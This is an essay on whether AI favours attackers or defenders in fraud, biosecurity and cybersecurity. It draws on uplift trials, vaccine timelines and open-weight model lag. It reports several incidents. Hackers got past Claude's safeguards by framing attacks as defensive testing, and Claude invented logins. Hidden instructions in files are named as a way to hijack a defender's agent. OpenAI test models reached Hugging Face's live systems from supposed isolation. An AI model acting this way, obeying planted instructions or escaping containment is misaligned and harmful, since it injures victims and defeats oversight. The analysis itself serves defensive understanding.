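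Banks also still differ in how well they guard against fraud. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) found that firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 34% of the money stolen in scams, although they handled only 19% of payments by value. Fraudsters seem to send the money to the firms that are worst at keeping them out.

The best evidence of progress in closing that gap comes from a change in British law. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most scam victims, and the firm that receives the money pays half. Frontier Economics found that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest initial fraud rates. One firm introduced new machine-learning models and began to hold risky payments, among other measures, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Frontier Economics can't separate the rule's effect from that of other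 changes, but several firms said the rule was a major reason they had invested. The PSR (2026) found no sign that the promise of a refund had made people significantly less careful. AI was part of the response, but the reimbursement rule gave firms more reason to use it.

### One delay for many kinds of scam

A bank that tries to recognize every scam needs to know about fake investments, fake lovers, fake police officers and whatever comes next. AI can produce new scams faster than a bank can write warnings about them. But most of these scams end with a payment, and a bank can delay a payment without knowing which scam led to it.

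In *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance*, Moore proposes that account holders choose transfer limits, delays and trusted contacts before any scammer approaches them. These protections reduce the breadth a defender needs, because the same delay works against a cloned voice, a forged invoice and a new kind of scam.

India may try this on a national scale. In *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), the Reserve Bank of India set out possible measures, including a one-hour delay on transfers above 10,000 rupees (roughly $100). During that hour, the customer could cancel, and the bank would have to ask for confirmation if the payment looked suspicious. Transfers above that amount account for about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, according to LatestLY. The delay could therefore apply to nearly all the losses, though it wouldn't necessarily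 prevent them. The evaluation in Britain did not cover the country's law on delayed payments, so the 21% fall there doesn't show how well delays work on their own.

An hour's delay is most useful against scams that depend on panic, such as a call saying the victim's account is under attack and the money must move now. It would do little for someone who has been in love with a scammer for months and has already paid nine times. Another person could help in such cases. In November, the RBI proposed letting customers choose a trusted person to approve transfers within an hour, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran. The FBI has also had some success contacting victims while a cryptocurrency scam is still going on. HSToday reports that since 2024 the FBI has warned more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or about $60,000 a person.

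Delays from fraud checks can cost honest customers money. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealand customer who wanted to transfer $500,000 to buy gold. His bank refused while it checked for a scam, and he said he paid more for the gold because the exchange rate had changed.

Scammers can also look for a payment method that no rule covers. In Britain, losses to scams involving international payments, which the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, and scams that sent money to cryptocurrency exchanges also increased. To keep the benefit of a delay, defenders would have to apply it to every common payment method, but there are far fewer payment methods than stories a scammer can tell.

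## Does AI favor biological attack or biodefense?

A biological attacker is in a breadth role. Before anything can spread, the attacker has to plan the work, obtain materials without raising suspicion, do skilled laboratory work, produce enough of the result and release it without being caught. As in Kremer's O-ring model, every step has to work. This is the reverse of the usual worry in computer security, where an attacker with one specialty faces a defender who needs many.

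After a release, defenders need a wider range of skills than the attacker. A contagious disease spreads with no further skill from the attacker, while defenders have to detect it, identify it, treat the sick, and develop and distribute a vaccine. The first patients might turn up at a rural hospital whose doctors have never seen the disease.

A novice may therefore benefit more from a broad assistant than from a deep one. An AI that excels at designing proteins is little use to someone who can't carry out a basic experiment, whereas one that is passable at every step could help throughout. But as with computer intrusions, the AI has to help with every step the user is weak at, and a novice has far more of these than a trained biologist. Bengio and colleagues note that experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or gives novices abilities they lacked.

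### What AI knows and what novices can do

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Researchers can't safely measure uplift in making a weapon. As Bengio and colleagues explain, such a study might break national laws or treaties, and its results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore rely on written tests and harmless tasks that resemble parts of the real work.

AI does extremely well on the written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers the practical troubleshooting that virologists usually learn from experience. The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that AI scored 45%, while leading virologists scored 22% in the areas they considered their strongest. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, beat 94% of experts at this kind of troubleshooting.

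Novices with AI also do much better on such tests than novices without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. (The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, seems to be an odds ratio.) On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28% and those with only the internet scored 5%. The novices with AI therefore did better than the virologists but worse than AI alone, which scored 45%. This comparison is rough because the scores come from different studies and perhaps different models. Still, people who don't know a field may well miss some of what an AI could tell them.

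The largest public trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a much less alarming result. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. They were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it. A random half could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with certain safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

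| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the easiest core task, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. The difference on the easiest task was statistically significant only among regular attenders. AI seemed to help people get further before they failed, since the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

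The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even the nine who finished were far from being able to carry out an attack. They had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy materials or hide what they were doing, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks and would have newer models. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far tests in this field are from estimating actual danger. The gap is large even for this trial, which is one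 of the most realistic.

Earlier trials by AI developers found little or no uplift, according to Bengio and colleagues, but they were small and soon went out of date. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models without safeguards gave people substantially more help than the internet alone on tasks that resembled parts of acquiring a biological weapon. It released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level. OpenAI took similar precautions with its own models, also without definitive evidence of danger. These precautions show that the companies were worried, but not how much their models would help.

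Wiblin also describes Anthropic research in which biologists with doctoral-level training did better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI, and improved more with each new generation of models. If that holds outside the tests, a trained biologist who lacks one specialty may gain more from AI than a novice would, as may a hacking group that lacks one skill.

### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. A novice can read an instruction to keep a sample clean but can't see from it what clean technique looks like. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

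*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation for part of the result. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one core task. Before starting the manual work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable way to combine them, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so nearly four in five seemed to have failed because of poor hands-on skill.

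But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage was closer to 41% than 21%. The 29 may have been more capable to begin with, in which case the others would have done worse even with good advice. Still, much of the failure came earlier than it first appeared, and the AI had often given wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift.

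Tacit knowledge also covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) write that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that basic competence is not rare, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI completed the easiest core task, which the organizers had expected to be hard because it relied on hands-on skill.

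Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier, but they think some misuse would need only basic skills. That claim is hard to check without doing the dangerous work. The low completion rate for the whole sequence suggests that most beginners can still fail when a task requires several basic skills in a row.

AI is weaker at judgment than at answering questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from 20 points where real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria for a good decision and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist might be able to supply such a hint, but a novice wouldn't know which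 one to give.

The barrier may also shrink as AI becomes able to see the work and then to do it. Some models can already give advice from photographs and live video. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. On the one task where the researchers checked, participants who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed. These results may reflect the models and users in the trial more than how much images could eventually help.

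*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) describes an automated laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. The person making the request needs much less skill, but people still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, fixed equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals, and nobody tested whether novices could use the system for something dangerous. For now, such a laboratory shifts the need for expertise from the person requesting an experiment to the people running the laboratory, who could notice suspicious requests if they were assigned to check for them.

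### Where defenders lose time

Defenders can stop some attacks before the laboratory work begins. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Bengio and colleagues say synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, so these checks cover many attack paths at once.

The comparison with known sequences has a weakness that AI can exploit. In 2025, a team at Microsoft used openly available AI protein-design tools to get past biosecurity checks, and then fixed the checks, according to The Washington Times (2025). The defenders found the gap first, which is encouraging, but the bioengineer Drew Endy wasn't convinced that the fix would be enough. He and his colleagues asked whether it is easier to get AI to design a harmful function or to detect one that nobody has seen before, and he still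 doesn't know the answer.

Better software also can't check an order placed with a company that doesn't use it. Screening roughly follows the weakest-link rule, because an attacker can look for the most careless supplier. In the United States, an executive order in May 2025 called for a revision of the 2024 screening framework, and *The Defender's Advantage*, an essay by aghuff, a commentator who is optimistic about biodefense, found no settled replacement.

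Early warning is very valuable if prevention fails, because when infections double every week, a response that starts a week earlier faces half as many cases. aghuff recounts that an American program that tests volunteers among arriving air travelers reported a new flu variant seven days before anyone else. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) expects AI to flag unusual patterns across separate records of human, animal and plant health. This work suits a broad assistant, as does combining a university's security logs, but someone still has to collect the samples and share the records.

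| Defense | What AI could speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Recognizing unfamiliar threats | Getting every supplier to screen |
| Surveillance | Spotting unusual patterns | Collecting samples and sharing data |
| Diagnostics | Designing tests | Checking, making and distributing them |
| Vaccines and treatments | Designing candidates | Trials, factories and public consent |
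| Protective equipment and clean air | Choosing where to use them | Buying, installing and using them |

Designing vaccines faster would do little by itself to make them available sooner. After scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, one company settled its vaccine's design within days. The first volunteer received a dose about 65 days after publication, and the first vaccines took 326 days. If design took five of those days, an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would still leave 321. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the total to 100.

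AI could do more by choosing vaccine candidates less likely to fail, or by helping to plan trials and run factories. But people's immune systems take weeks to respond to a vaccine, and trials have to follow volunteers long enough to see whether the vaccine is safe and effective. Factories need money before anyone knows which disease is coming. Gavi, which finances vaccines for lower-income countries, says there is still no predictable funding for the large-scale rollout that an engineered pandemic would require.

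A vaccine also has to keep working, and people have to be willing to take it. aghuff cites American data on children and adolescents in which protection against hospitalization with COVID-19 fell from 52% in the first four months after a dose to 19% by a year. In August 2025, the US health department canceled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies can redesign fastest, saying that their risks outweighed their benefits for respiratory viruses. A better AI model wouldn't have reversed that decision, and it can't consent to vaccination for patients.

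### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Scientists know of more than 1,500 human pathogens, and an attacker might alter one of them. A defender couldn't realistically prepare a separate vaccine and test for each. A good mask or air filter doesn't depend on knowing which pathogen is in the air, so it can protect against many of them. A rural hospital could have both in place before it knew what its patients had.

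These measures can also help when they work only some of the time. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to three others on average. Cleaner air that prevents half of those infections lowers the average to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. If masks prevent half of the remainder, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure is enough alone, and many people still catch the disease, so containing an outbreak can tolerate more failure than the weakest-link rule implies.

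Air filters do little against a disease that spreads through food or touch, and masks work only if people wear them. If each case led to ten others, the same two measures would still leave each case leading to 2.5 others on average, so the outbreak would keep growing. Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, which work against many viruses, could add protection, though they need trials and factories too.

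Vaccine technology that companies can quickly adapt to new diseases is general in a weaker sense, because they still have to test and make each new vaccine. Filters and masks avoid that wait, and most of their benefit comes from buying and using them, which hardly requires AI. They also make hospitals less dependent on experts, human or AI, in each new disease.

### Does offense have the advantage?

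Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A 2025 RAND paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues reaches the same conclusion about the present. As *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes it, four of five broad differences favor attackers:

- Pathogens spread faster than defenders can develop and distribute vaccines.
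- Attacking costs far less than preparing a defense.
- Attackers can choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, while one failure could be disastrous for defenders.

The fifth, access to tools and knowledge, favors defenders, who have more money and can work openly. This is the advantage that general-purpose AI most obviously threatens, because a model can give expert advice to someone without a university or colleagues.

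The argument about speed is the hardest to answer, because vaccines take so long. The other three arguments are weaker than they look. Masks and filters reduce the number of pathogens that defenders have to prepare for separately. They can also keep one infection from becoming a pandemic. Attackers can try again after a failure, but each failed attempt uses up time and materials and may attract the police. Novices in the 2025 trial could make as many attempts as they liked, with no need for secrecy, and most still didn't finish.

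aghuff argues that defenders have the structural advantage. An attacker has to get every step right in secret, whereas a defender can build general systems for detecting diseases and making vaccines, and use them against one threat after another. The essay puts about 76% confidence in this, provided that governments regulate and fund the work properly. That proviso concedes a great deal, since the same essay describes canceled vaccine projects and unsettled screening rules. It describes what defenders could achieve, while the RAND paper is closer to describing where they are.

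Both views also depend on who is attacking. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that each pair of opponents has its own balance. A lone amateur may fail in the laboratory, long before vaccines matter. A state program is less likely to fail there and, like a state hacking team, has less to gain from AI's general advice. But it may not attack, for fear that the disease would spread to its own people. In the essay's invented example, one country's border walls remove that fear for a neighbor with biological weapons, making the neighbor more likely to attack.

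Masks and vaccines might have a similar effect if only one side has them, since a state that can protect its own population has less to fear from releasing a disease. But they could discourage attackers if the targets have them too. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center uses the term "deterrence by resilience" for making an attacker doubt that the attack would succeed or spread. RAND's 2026 plan for preventing AI-assisted attacks also treats preparedness as a deterrent, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). This deterrence should work better on a government or an organized group than on someone who wants to cause harm whatever the consequences.

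AI has probably not changed the balance much yet. Novices with chatbots failed at most of the laboratory work, and the RAND plan's lead author told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. But attackers seem likely to benefit from the next changes sooner than defenders. Someone with laboratory training who lacks one specialty can use better advice on the day a model comes out, if its safeguards allow. Defenders already employ specialists in most of the fields they need, so broad advice helps them less, and their long delays come from trials, factories and budgets.

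Money could shorten some of those delays. In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will use AI to strengthen the country's defenses against biological threats. How much the lab helps will depend partly on whether factories are ready to make what it designs.

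## What separates the two sides when both can use the same AI?

The argument from breadth assumes that defenders can use AI as quickly and reliably as attackers can. This assumption fails for vaccines, which need trials and factories however good the AI is. It looks more plausible in computer security, where a hospital and a criminal can often subscribe to the same model on the same day. But the model may still be much more useful to one than to the other. Mistakes harm the hospital more, and it changes more slowly. On the other hand, it knows its own systems better and may sometimes get the best models first.

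### Mistakes cost defenders more

An AI model that gets a job right 90% of the time is more reliable for someone who can retry than for someone who needs every attempt to work. Suppose an attacker needs one working exploit and can see immediately whether each attempt works. The attacker has a 99.9% chance of getting one within three tries. A hospital that lets the same model write and install 20 fixes needs all of them to leave its systems running, and the chance of that is 12%.

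Let p be the chance that the model gets a job right, and let G be the value of a success. An attacker whose attempts cost c each gains on average if p × G is greater than c. If an attempt costs 1% of G, even a model that succeeds 2% of the time is worth using. A defender who loses L from each mistake gains on average only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. With a 90% reliable model, the defender loses on average if a bad fix does more than nine times as much harm as a good fix does good. A fix that takes patient records offline could easily do that much harm, since most fixes remove flaws that attackers would never have used.

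The essay *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* illustrates the attacker's side with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the hackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing and gave it 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the hackers had to check its results. But an intruder loses little when an AI invents a password, while the hospital's staff could lose a night's work if one reported an intrusion that never happened.

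Attempts are also cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC estimate that a leading model from early 2026 could make a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company for about £65. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), completed a 32-step simulated attack once in ten tries. The best closed models, which run only on their developers' terms, did so six or seven times. If each try with Kimi K3 cost £65, a success would cost about £650 on average. Retrying is riskier against a real defender, though, and the NCSC found that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect.

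Defenders can narrow the gap by testing the AI's work and making its actions reversible. Suppose the hospital first tries each fix on a copy of its systems, the test catches nine in ten bad fixes, and the model replaces any that fail. About 1.1% of the installed fixes are then bad, and there is an 80% chance that all 20 work. If each bad fix takes systems down for a day, the expected downtime falls from 48 hours to about five. If staff can also restore the previous version within 15 minutes, it falls to just over three minutes. Testing lets the hospital discard bad attempts before they do much harm, as the attacker already could.

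This works better for some jobs than for others. Staff can reconnect a machine that an AI disconnected by mistake, but they can't get stolen records back after an AI dismisses a real alert. Testing also delays the fix, and a small hospital may have no spare copy of its systems to test on.

People are also less forgiving of machines' mistakes. The essay compares security with self-driving cars. Cruise lost its California permit for driverless cars after one of its vehicles was involved in a serious injury to a pedestrian in 2023, and then suspended operations nationwide. An analyst who disconnects the wrong machine has to explain the mistake, but a company may stop using an AI agent that does the same. Attackers can also try to manipulate a defender's AI, for example by hiding instructions in a file it reads. They gain more from this when the AI has more permissions.

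Limits on an agent's permissions would reduce that danger, but only if they hold. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, from an environment OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the incident on poor containment more than on the models, and note that an organization doesn't need to own a leading model to practice containment.

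### Organizations that adopt late

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone distinguish leading-edge companies such as Google from "trailing-edge" organizations, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. Google can quickly turn new research into better defenses. Murphy and Stone think the general balance between offense and defense is the wrong question for trailing-edge organizations, because these organizations won't use much of what AI offers defenders.

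Their main example is Equifax, a large credit reporting agency that knew about the danger. In March 2017, the makers of Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax, whose staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Hackers began attacking through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax shut it down at the end of July. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that Equifax automate its updates and keep an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company hadn't followed the advice.

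Murphy and Stone think AI could have found the forgotten application. But ordinary software can keep an inventory too, and Equifax already knew it needed one. Like the hospital executives who know what needs doing but lack the capacity to do it, Equifax would have gained little from advice alone.

AI offers defenders several other benefits, which Murphy and Stone expect to reach slow organizations late.

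| What AI offers | Why slow organizations benefit late |
|---|---|
| Faster fixes from suppliers | They wait months to install the fixes |
| Review of new code before release | Most of the code they run already exists |
| An up-to-date inventory of systems | Someone has to connect it to an unusual mix of old equipment |
| Detection of suspicious activity | It needs the same integration work and costs money to run |

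Murphy and Stone's 2025 argument is now partly out of date. They wrote that suppliers' speed at producing fixes wasn't the main problem, citing Google's figure that 96.9% of the previously unknown flaws its researchers reported had a fix before the publication deadline. The volunteers who received Project Glasswing's reports have been much slower. Murphy and Stone also thought AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code, but models have since improved a great deal at software. Even with better models, a hospital still needs permission to take a scanner out of service for an update.

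They expect many organizations to invest only after an attack, and then find they can't hire anyone because the same wave of attacks has hit everyone else. There were signs of such a shortage in October 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a burst of critical flaw disclosures called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that it had strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert reads the strain as a sign that the system is working, which may be truer for organizations that got help than for those still waiting.

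Slow organizations can benefit from AI without adopting it themselves if their suppliers use it and updates install automatically. Eventually, they might not need the supplier either. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier imagine organizations whose AI finds and patches flaws in software they bought from others. This would help the forty hospitals with an old scheduling program that nobody maintains. But the three writers acknowledge questions about whether the patches would be correct and who would be liable if they weren't.

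Some attackers are slow to adopt AI too. Scam companies still rely on forced labor because it costs less than AI. But every hospital has to withstand the attackers that adopt first, and those attackers can target the hospitals that adopt last. Comparing average adoption speeds therefore makes the defenders' position look better than it is.

### What only the defender knows

*Who Will AI Help More—Attackers or Defenders?* (Miessler, 2023) contains a forecast based on one of the advantages on Lohn's list, defenders' ability to see their own networks. Miessler, a security writer, expected attackers to lead for three to five years because they could use AI with public information straight away, while no AI could yet take in a whole company's networks, applications, users and policies. Once AI could do that, he expected defenders to take the lead, because attackers would never have such a complete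 and up-to-date picture. He called the three-to-five-year range a guess, applied it to the most capable organizations and expected others to take much longer.

Miessler published the forecast in July 2023, so the lead should pass to the other side between July 2026 and July 2028. The forecast can look newer because Schneier on Security's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (2025) quoted it with the comment "I agree." Kevin Mandia, who runs the AI security company Armadin, gave a similar date at the 2026 RSA Conference, predicting "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications.

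In 2023, Miessler thought defenders were waiting for better technology, which was likely to arrive. In September 2026, however, he added a note saying that the attackers' biggest advantage is now the bureaucracy that defenders work in. Bureaucracy may not improve on any schedule, so his original dates are harder to rely on.

Inside knowledge could help defenders decide what to fix first. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 weaknesses, only 20 of which lead to patient records. Staff could use an AI with inside knowledge of the network to identify those 20 and fix them first. An outsider who tries weaknesses at random needs almost 50 attempts on average to find one of them, and each attempt might raise an alarm. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that there are far more ways to break a system than to build it correctly. The example partly answers this objection, because defenders who know which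 weaknesses matter don't have to fix everything at once.

The best direct evidence comes from Aikido, a company that uses AI for penetration tests, in which an organization has someone attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Across 1,000 tests, those with full access to the source code found seven times as many critical problems as those with partial access. But Aikido has an interest in persuading customers to share their code. Customers who gave full access may also have had different software from those who didn't, and outsiders may be unable to reach some of the extra problems. A fair test would run the same AI on the same systems with and without inside access, but nobody seems to have published an independent one.

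Keeping source code private may not protect software for long. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, whose code is public, and it built working exploits for eight. It also produced eight complete exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code. The two programs differ in many ways, and a patch shows an attacker where to look, so these results don't measure how much access to the source code helps. But they show that AI can often build exploits without it.

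But an outsider can't learn from a program's code which server holds the patient records, which doctor is traveling this week or which pump the hospital plans to replace. The hospital's AI can use such facts only if someone has recorded them, and Equifax didn't even know what software it was running. Intruders who get in can also read any records they find, and in the espionage campaign the attackers used Claude to sort the stolen data. A complete description of the hospital's systems would help its AI, but it would also be one of the first things an intruder would want to steal.

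### How long does early access last?

Developers can decide who uses a closed model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which gave the defenders in Project Glasswing a head start. At the end of September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but didn't work on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues all work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but British government testers also found that the safeguards on other recent open-weight models barely hindered them.

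UK AISI measured the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched at hacking | Lag |
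|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), single tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), long attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, combined index | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026), long attacks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

Other estimates are similar. The US government's testing center, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag had shortened by mid-2026 and has stayed about the same since then.

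Half a year is enough time for Mozilla to search Firefox and send users the fixes, but a hospital that takes the average of 471 days to install a fix needs much longer. If the fix came out on the day a closed model found the flaw, and an open-weight model could find the same flaw six and a half months later, the hospital would still be exposed for another nine months. It probably wouldn't have had early access itself, either. The lag gives defenders a head start only if the developer restricts the closed model or its safeguards hold, since attackers could otherwise use that model too.

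In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has made it pointless to debate who should get the strongest closed models. This goes too far, because a few months of early access matter a great deal to organizations that can fix software quickly. But early access does little for everyone else unless those fixes reach them in time.

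Even users who install every update immediately can be exposed, because Firefox's developers publish fixes in its public code before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, and it built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the number of Firefox users at over 200 million, so a criminal might gain far more than $1,000. Mozilla could reduce the danger for every user, without requiring anything of them, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and sending it out.

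Open-weight models help defenders too. No developer can change or withdraw a model that a hospital runs on its own computers. Such models can also be cheaper. In UK AISI's tests, tasks that Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both always solved cost an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices.

### Countries that can lose access

Events in June 2026 showed the value of a model that nobody can withdraw. On June 12, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners working in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1, with tighter safeguards. Only approved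 American institutions and certain trusted partners got access to the more specialized one.

A Canadian hospital that relied on the first model to investigate alerts at night would have lost that protection for 19 days. Attackers could still have used open-source AI agents, because an order to Anthropic doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the company Dream found that hackers had used such agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

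Woodward and Rogoyski compare a country without access to the best AI to a trailing-edge organization, since its attackers may have better AI than its defenders. They suggest that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models in their own data centers and keep open-weight models as a fallback. The open-weight models would be about half a year behind the best ones, and China could restrict future releases just as the United States did. But they also say that AI-run attacks have so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. A country can fix many of these without the best AI, so losing access for a few weeks is probably less dangerous for now than leaving them unfixed.

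### If breadth were equal

Even if AI made the hospital's two security staff and their attacker equally skilled in every specialty, the attacker could still discard failed attempts, while a bad fix could stop the hospital's work. The staff would still need approval to change systems, many of them old, but they would also still know which computers matter most. These differences come from having to run a hospital while defending it.

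Breadth does affect the size of the differences. A defender with more fronts must make more changes, which gives it more chances to make a serious mistake. Some of the delay in adopting AI also comes from missing skills, and broader competence would shorten that part. For example, staff who can't judge advice about a pump are right to hesitate before following it.

Inside knowledge depends on breadth more than the other factors do. Information about a hospital is scattered across its login records, purchase orders, equipment manuals and network diagrams, and few people can understand all of them. An AI general enough to read them together would help the hospital, while an outsider with the same AI would have much less to read.

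Whether the two sides have equal breadth depends on which models each can use. While only vetted defenders can use a new model, they may be ahead in many specialties at once. When an open-weight model catches up, attackers get the same breadth within days. If a hospital hasn't used the months before that to fix its systems and record what it knows, it then faces attackers who can retry more easily and adapt faster than it can.

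## How should this change forecasts of which side AI speeds up more?

Differential acceleration means that AI speeds up one side's work, or one kind of technology, more than another. Someone forecasting it for the rural hospital would ask whether its two security staff or the criminals who attack it will benefit more from AI over, say, the next two years.

The idea began as advice about what to build. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took up the idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He urged people to build technologies that make defending easier than attacking, and called this d/acc, short for defensive acceleration (the d also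 stands for several other words).

Masks and air filters fit this advice well, since nobody can attack with a mask, but general-purpose AI fits it badly. Guo and colleagues list defensive skills that attackers can reuse. A model that writes patches can also write exploits, and one that configures machines automatically can also install malware on them. When the same model helps both sides, forecasting which side gains more depends less on the model's abilities than on who can use it, which skills they lacked before, and how soon they can act on its output.

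### Speed, automation and fewer break-ins

"AI speeds up defense" can mean that defenders finish a task faster, that AI does a larger share of their work, or that fewer attacks succeed. Forecasters often switch between these meanings.

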